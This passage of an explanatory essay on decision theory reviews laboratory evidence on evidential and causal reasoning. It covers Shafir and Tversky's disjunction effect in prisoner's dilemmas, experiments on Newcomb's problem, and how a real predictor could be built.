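| Selfish, follows EDT, expects him to match her | Confesses | Confesses | Stays silent |
| Cares half as much about him, follows CDT | Confesses | Stays silent | Stays silent if she is over 42% confident that he will |
| Thinks informing is always wrong | Stays silent | Stays silent | Stays silent |

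The design can't distinguish EDT from FDT. An FDT agent who thinks the stranger reasons as she does makes the same choices as the EDT agent, provided the stranger chose without learning anything about her move.

### Shafir and Tversky's players

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used this design in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants were sometimes told that their opponent had competed, sometimes that the opponent had cooperated, and sometimes nothing. Many competed when they knew the opponent's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't. *Eristic reasoning*, a later paper on how people cope with extreme uncertainty, gives the cooperation rate as 37 per cent when the opponent's move was unknown. The rates usually quoted for the known moves are 16 per cent when the opponent had cooperated and 3 per cent when the opponent had competed.

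If the players had cooperated out of concern for their opponents, they should have cooperated at least as often after learning that an opponent had cooperated. A wish to repay kindness would have given them even more reason to do so. Yet after learning this, they cooperated less than half as often as when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

We can also use these rates to check whether players cooperated because they cared about more than money. Consider a player who thinks her choice has no bearing on her opponent's. Whatever her utilities for the four outcomes, if she would compete against both a known cooperator and a known competitor, she should also compete when she doesn't know which she faces. So only people who would cooperate in at least one of the known situations should cooperate in the unknown one. At most 16 + 3 = 19 per cent of choices fit that description, which leaves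 at least 18 of the 37 percentage points unexplained. Guilt, generosity or a dislike of unequal payoffs can't account for this remainder, as long as players feel the same way about each outcome in all three situations.

The step from the known cases to the unknown one is an instance of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* retells his example of a businessman thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. This is sensible because his purchase gives him no evidence about the election. A selfish EDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma does get evidence about her opponent's choice from her own, so she can violate the principle, as many of the participants did.

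A critic who wants to keep CDT could still say that the players' utilities changed between situations. Cooperating may symbolise trust, in Nozick's sense, when you don't know the other player's move, but not when you know they have already cooperated. The critic must then distinguish outcomes by what the player knew when she chose, as well as by what each person received.

### Reluctance to think ahead

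Shafir and Tversky thought people who are uncertain often fail to consider properly what they would do in each case. They had found the same failure where evidential reasoning couldn't be responsible, so they didn't conclude that their participants were following EDT.

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, a companion paper, describes people who have one good reason to accept an offer if an event has happened and a different good reason if it hasn't. When they don't know whether it has happened, neither reason seems to apply, and they may turn the offer down. One test used a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, which people could play a second time. Someone who has just won can afford the risk, and someone who has just lost may want to recover the money. People who would play again after either result were often unwilling to do so before they knew the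 result. Playing again is no evidence about how the first gamble came out, so EDT can't explain their reluctance.

Shafir and Tversky also found that people satisfied the sure-thing principle once they became aware of what they would choose in each case. This finding can be used to test Shafir and Tversky's explanation against the evidential one. If players stop cooperating when told that they would compete if they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, they were probably not reasoning as an EDT agent does, because an EDT agent already knows this about herself.

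*Eristic reasoning* reports two more interpretations, wishful thinking and loyalty to a principle, and adds that some people stop considering outcomes because that brings relief from uncertainty. Wishful thinking isn't enough by itself, because a selfish player who talks herself into believing her opponent will cooperate still earns more by competing. She also has to think, or half think, that her own cooperation makes his more likely. Loyalty to a principle has a different problem, because a player who cooperates on principle shouldn't stop when she learns that her opponent has cooperated too.

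Concern for others may still contribute to the effect if the strength of that concern depends on what players know. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) describes a theory in which players who don't know the other's move pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the other player's. This amounts to a higher weight *w* when players are uncertain.

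The 2026 experiment supports a similar conclusion. It measured how much each participant generally favoured others when dividing resources. It also fitted a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two responses. The model's starting point was used to estimate how far a player leaned towards cooperation before weighing the payoffs. The effect appeared again, more than thirty years after the original study, and changes in this initial lean between the uncertain and certain conditions accounted for a substantial part of it. The effect was largest among people with moderate concern for others, which makes sense if very selfish people compete and very generous people cooperate regardless of what they know.

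If players cooperate more when they don't know the other person's move than when they do, CDT with a fixed set of values doesn't describe them, but this doesn't show that they were reasoning evidentially. An experimenter could learn more by telling players that a coin flip had determined the other person's move, without revealing the result. Players who cooperate for evidential reasons would then defect, while those who cooperate because uncertainty makes them more generous would keep cooperating, since a real person would still receive the money.

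Simple confusion explains Shafir and Tversky's results less well than it might seem to. Players who misread the payoffs or pressed the wrong key would have cooperated by mistake in all three situations, but hardly anyone cooperated when they knew the other player had competed. If the players were confused, it was specifically about what to do when they didn't know the other player's move.

But people play these games badly even when neither generosity nor uncertainty can explain it. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. They knew it followed the *Grim* strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then always defects. They therefore had nobody to be kind to and no uncertainty about their opponent's strategy. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants made the rational choice throughout,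 and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Repeated play is harder than a single game, so these figures don't carry over directly to Shafir and Tversky's participants. But they do make it risky to infer a precise utility function or decision theory from what somebody does in a laboratory game.

Changing the payoffs won't necessarily separate values from ways of reasoning either. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that vary the payoffs, with 1,993 participants in total. Such experiments can show which payoffs people respond to, but a response often fits both explanations. Suppose we raise the sentence for mutual confession in Twinky's case from five years to eight. This makes both a selfish EDT agent and a CDT agent who cares half as much about her partner as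 about herself more willing to cooperate. The EDT agent now needs to be only about 59 per cent confident that her partner will match her, down from 71. The CDT agent used to need 42 per cent confidence in her partner's silence, and she now stays silent however likely he is to confess.

### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Newcomb's problem is useful to an experimenter because someone who takes one box can't be doing it for a partner's sake.

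Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants a Newcomb problem at the end of their session. A computer program from MIT had supposedly studied each person's earlier answers and predicted the final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points or nothing. The participants read that 92 per cent of people who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of people who chose both boxes. At these rates, an EDT agent who wants points expects 0.92 × 250 = 230 from taking only Box B and 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 from taking both. Twenty-six participants took only Box B.

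Neal (2026) raises several objections to this experiment in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The program didn't exist. The stakes were worth about a dollar, so the participants may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the program's record or think for long. The whole session, including several dozen earlier questions, took about 40 minutes.

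Because Box A holds only 20 points, even a minor value, such as a slight wish not to look greedy in front of the experimenter, could lead a CDT agent to leave them. An unspoken suspicion that the choice affects the other box could have the same effect, but with a prize of 250 points, the participant would need to give it a probability above 20/250, or 8 per cent. In the standard case, where the amounts are $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is one in a thousand.

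The same people had just played prisoner's dilemmas, so the experiment also gives some evidence of how the two choices are related. Neal notes that Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new participants. Still, if a rule that accurate had been used to fill the boxes, an EDT agent would have had good reason to take one box, since with these prizes she needs only 54 per cent accuracy.

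*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier results and adds two larger experiments. In 1974, after Martin Gardner discussed Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American* and included an argument for each side, 652 readers sent in their choices. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, with only 19 people.

| | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
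| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

In both new experiments, participants imagined a game show host offering them $1,000, which they could take or refuse. A machine that had made two million predictions without an error had already put $1 million in their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. Refusing therefore corresponds to taking one box.

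The swing from 85 to 34 per cent followed three changes. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive, which makes it harder to suppose that the choice affects the prediction. It also had four comprehension questions instead of two, and the new ones drew attention to cases where the machine is wrong. The participants came from a different online platform. Shafir and Tversky's description had already explained how the program made its predictions, and most of their participants still took one box, so the researchers suspect that the extra questions mattered more than the extra sentence, but this is a guess because all three things changed at once. About 71 per cent of the people recruited for each experiment failed the checks and were left out of the analysis.

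### What the two-boxers wanted to hear

The same participants also imagined waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would rather learn they had made. A CDT agent who wants money should take the $1,000 but hope to learn that she refused it, because refusing would be excellent evidence that she is a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it, and only 5 preferred to learn that they had refused it.

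This suggests that many of them weren't CDT agents in the sense philosophers have in mind. Suppose a participant cares only about money and thinks the probability of the million is higher by *d* if she refused the $1,000. She should prefer to learn that she took the $1,000 only if *d* is below 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If she does prefer this, she must think her choice is almost no evidence about the prediction, despite the machine's record. But under EDT, someone with that belief should also take the $1,000, so her choice is no evidence that she prefers CDT.

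Neal quotes a related suggestion by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that Shafir and Tversky's participants may have thought the program worked by detecting what causes people's initial inclinations. If so, a participant who already knew which way she was inclined would learn nothing more about the forecast from her final choice, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes. Neal doubts that the participants believed this. People who answered the morning-after question may also have named the choice they would be prouder of, without thinking about their bank balance.

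Many people are *future-biased*, which means that, other things being equal, they would rather have a pain in their past than in their future. The researchers also tested whether this bias is more common among two-boxers, as might be expected because they treat the contents of the box as already settled. In the second experiment, 38 per cent of two-boxers were future-biased, compared with 42 per cent of one-boxers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

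### A predictor that an experimenter could build

In experiments with imaginary predictors, it is unclear what participants believe. Neal describes how to build a real predictor without unusual technology. It sorts people into categories based on things like their history or crude brain measurements, and estimates how many in each category take one box.

Suppose half the participants belong to a category in which 80 per cent take one box, and the other half to a category in which 20 per cent do. If the predictor predicts that everyone in the first category will take one box and everyone in the second will take two, it will be right about 80 per cent of the one-boxers and 80 per cent of the two-boxers.

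Participants who know the rule must not also know their category. A woman who knows both, and is in the first category, can be certain that the opaque box is full. Her choice gives her no further information, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, she can infer from taking one box that she is 80 per cent likely to be in the first. Telling people how accurate the predictor is may also change what they choose, so the experimenter has to find a figure that remains true after the participants have heard it.

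An experimenter could use a category-based predictor of this kind to run the test that varies accuracy and prize, which would tell EDT from a fixed preference for leaving the money. Shafir and Tversky used one prize and one record of accuracy, as did the game-show experiments, so their results can't show whether the same person switches to two boxes when the predictor becomes less accurate. The experimenter could replace half of the forecasts with coin tosses, lowering the accuracy from 80 to 65 per cent, and choose prizes that would make an EDT agent switch.

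### From choices to reasons

Even an ideal version of that experiment would only identify how people choose. Shafir and Tversky held that without backwards causation there are no grounds for taking one box, so they attributed their one-boxers' choices to *quasi-magical thinking*, which means acting as though one's choice could influence what is in the box without actually believing that it can. An EDT agent has no magical belief, explicit or otherwise, and takes one box because her choice is evidence about what the box contains. Shafir and Tversky had to assume something close to CDT before they looked at the data in order to call the choice a mistake.

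Another approach is to test which answer people move towards as they come to understand the problem. Stanovich and West (1999) take up this kind of question when they study why people's choices depart from theorists' standards. The approach works well where everyone agrees on what understanding involves, as with a misread payoff table. It is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, because it is hard to explain the case without favouring one side. In the second game-show experiment, participants answered four questions that required them to hold the prediction fixed and compare the payoffs, which is how two-boxers set out the problem. Asking them instead what usually happens to people who refuse the $1,000 might have moved them towards one-boxing.

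Philosophers presumably understand the problem better than most participants, but they still disagree. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a survey in which about 31 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40 per cent two-boxing. Neal, who argues for taking both boxes when the predictor works from categories, remarks that, whichever side is right, many people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.
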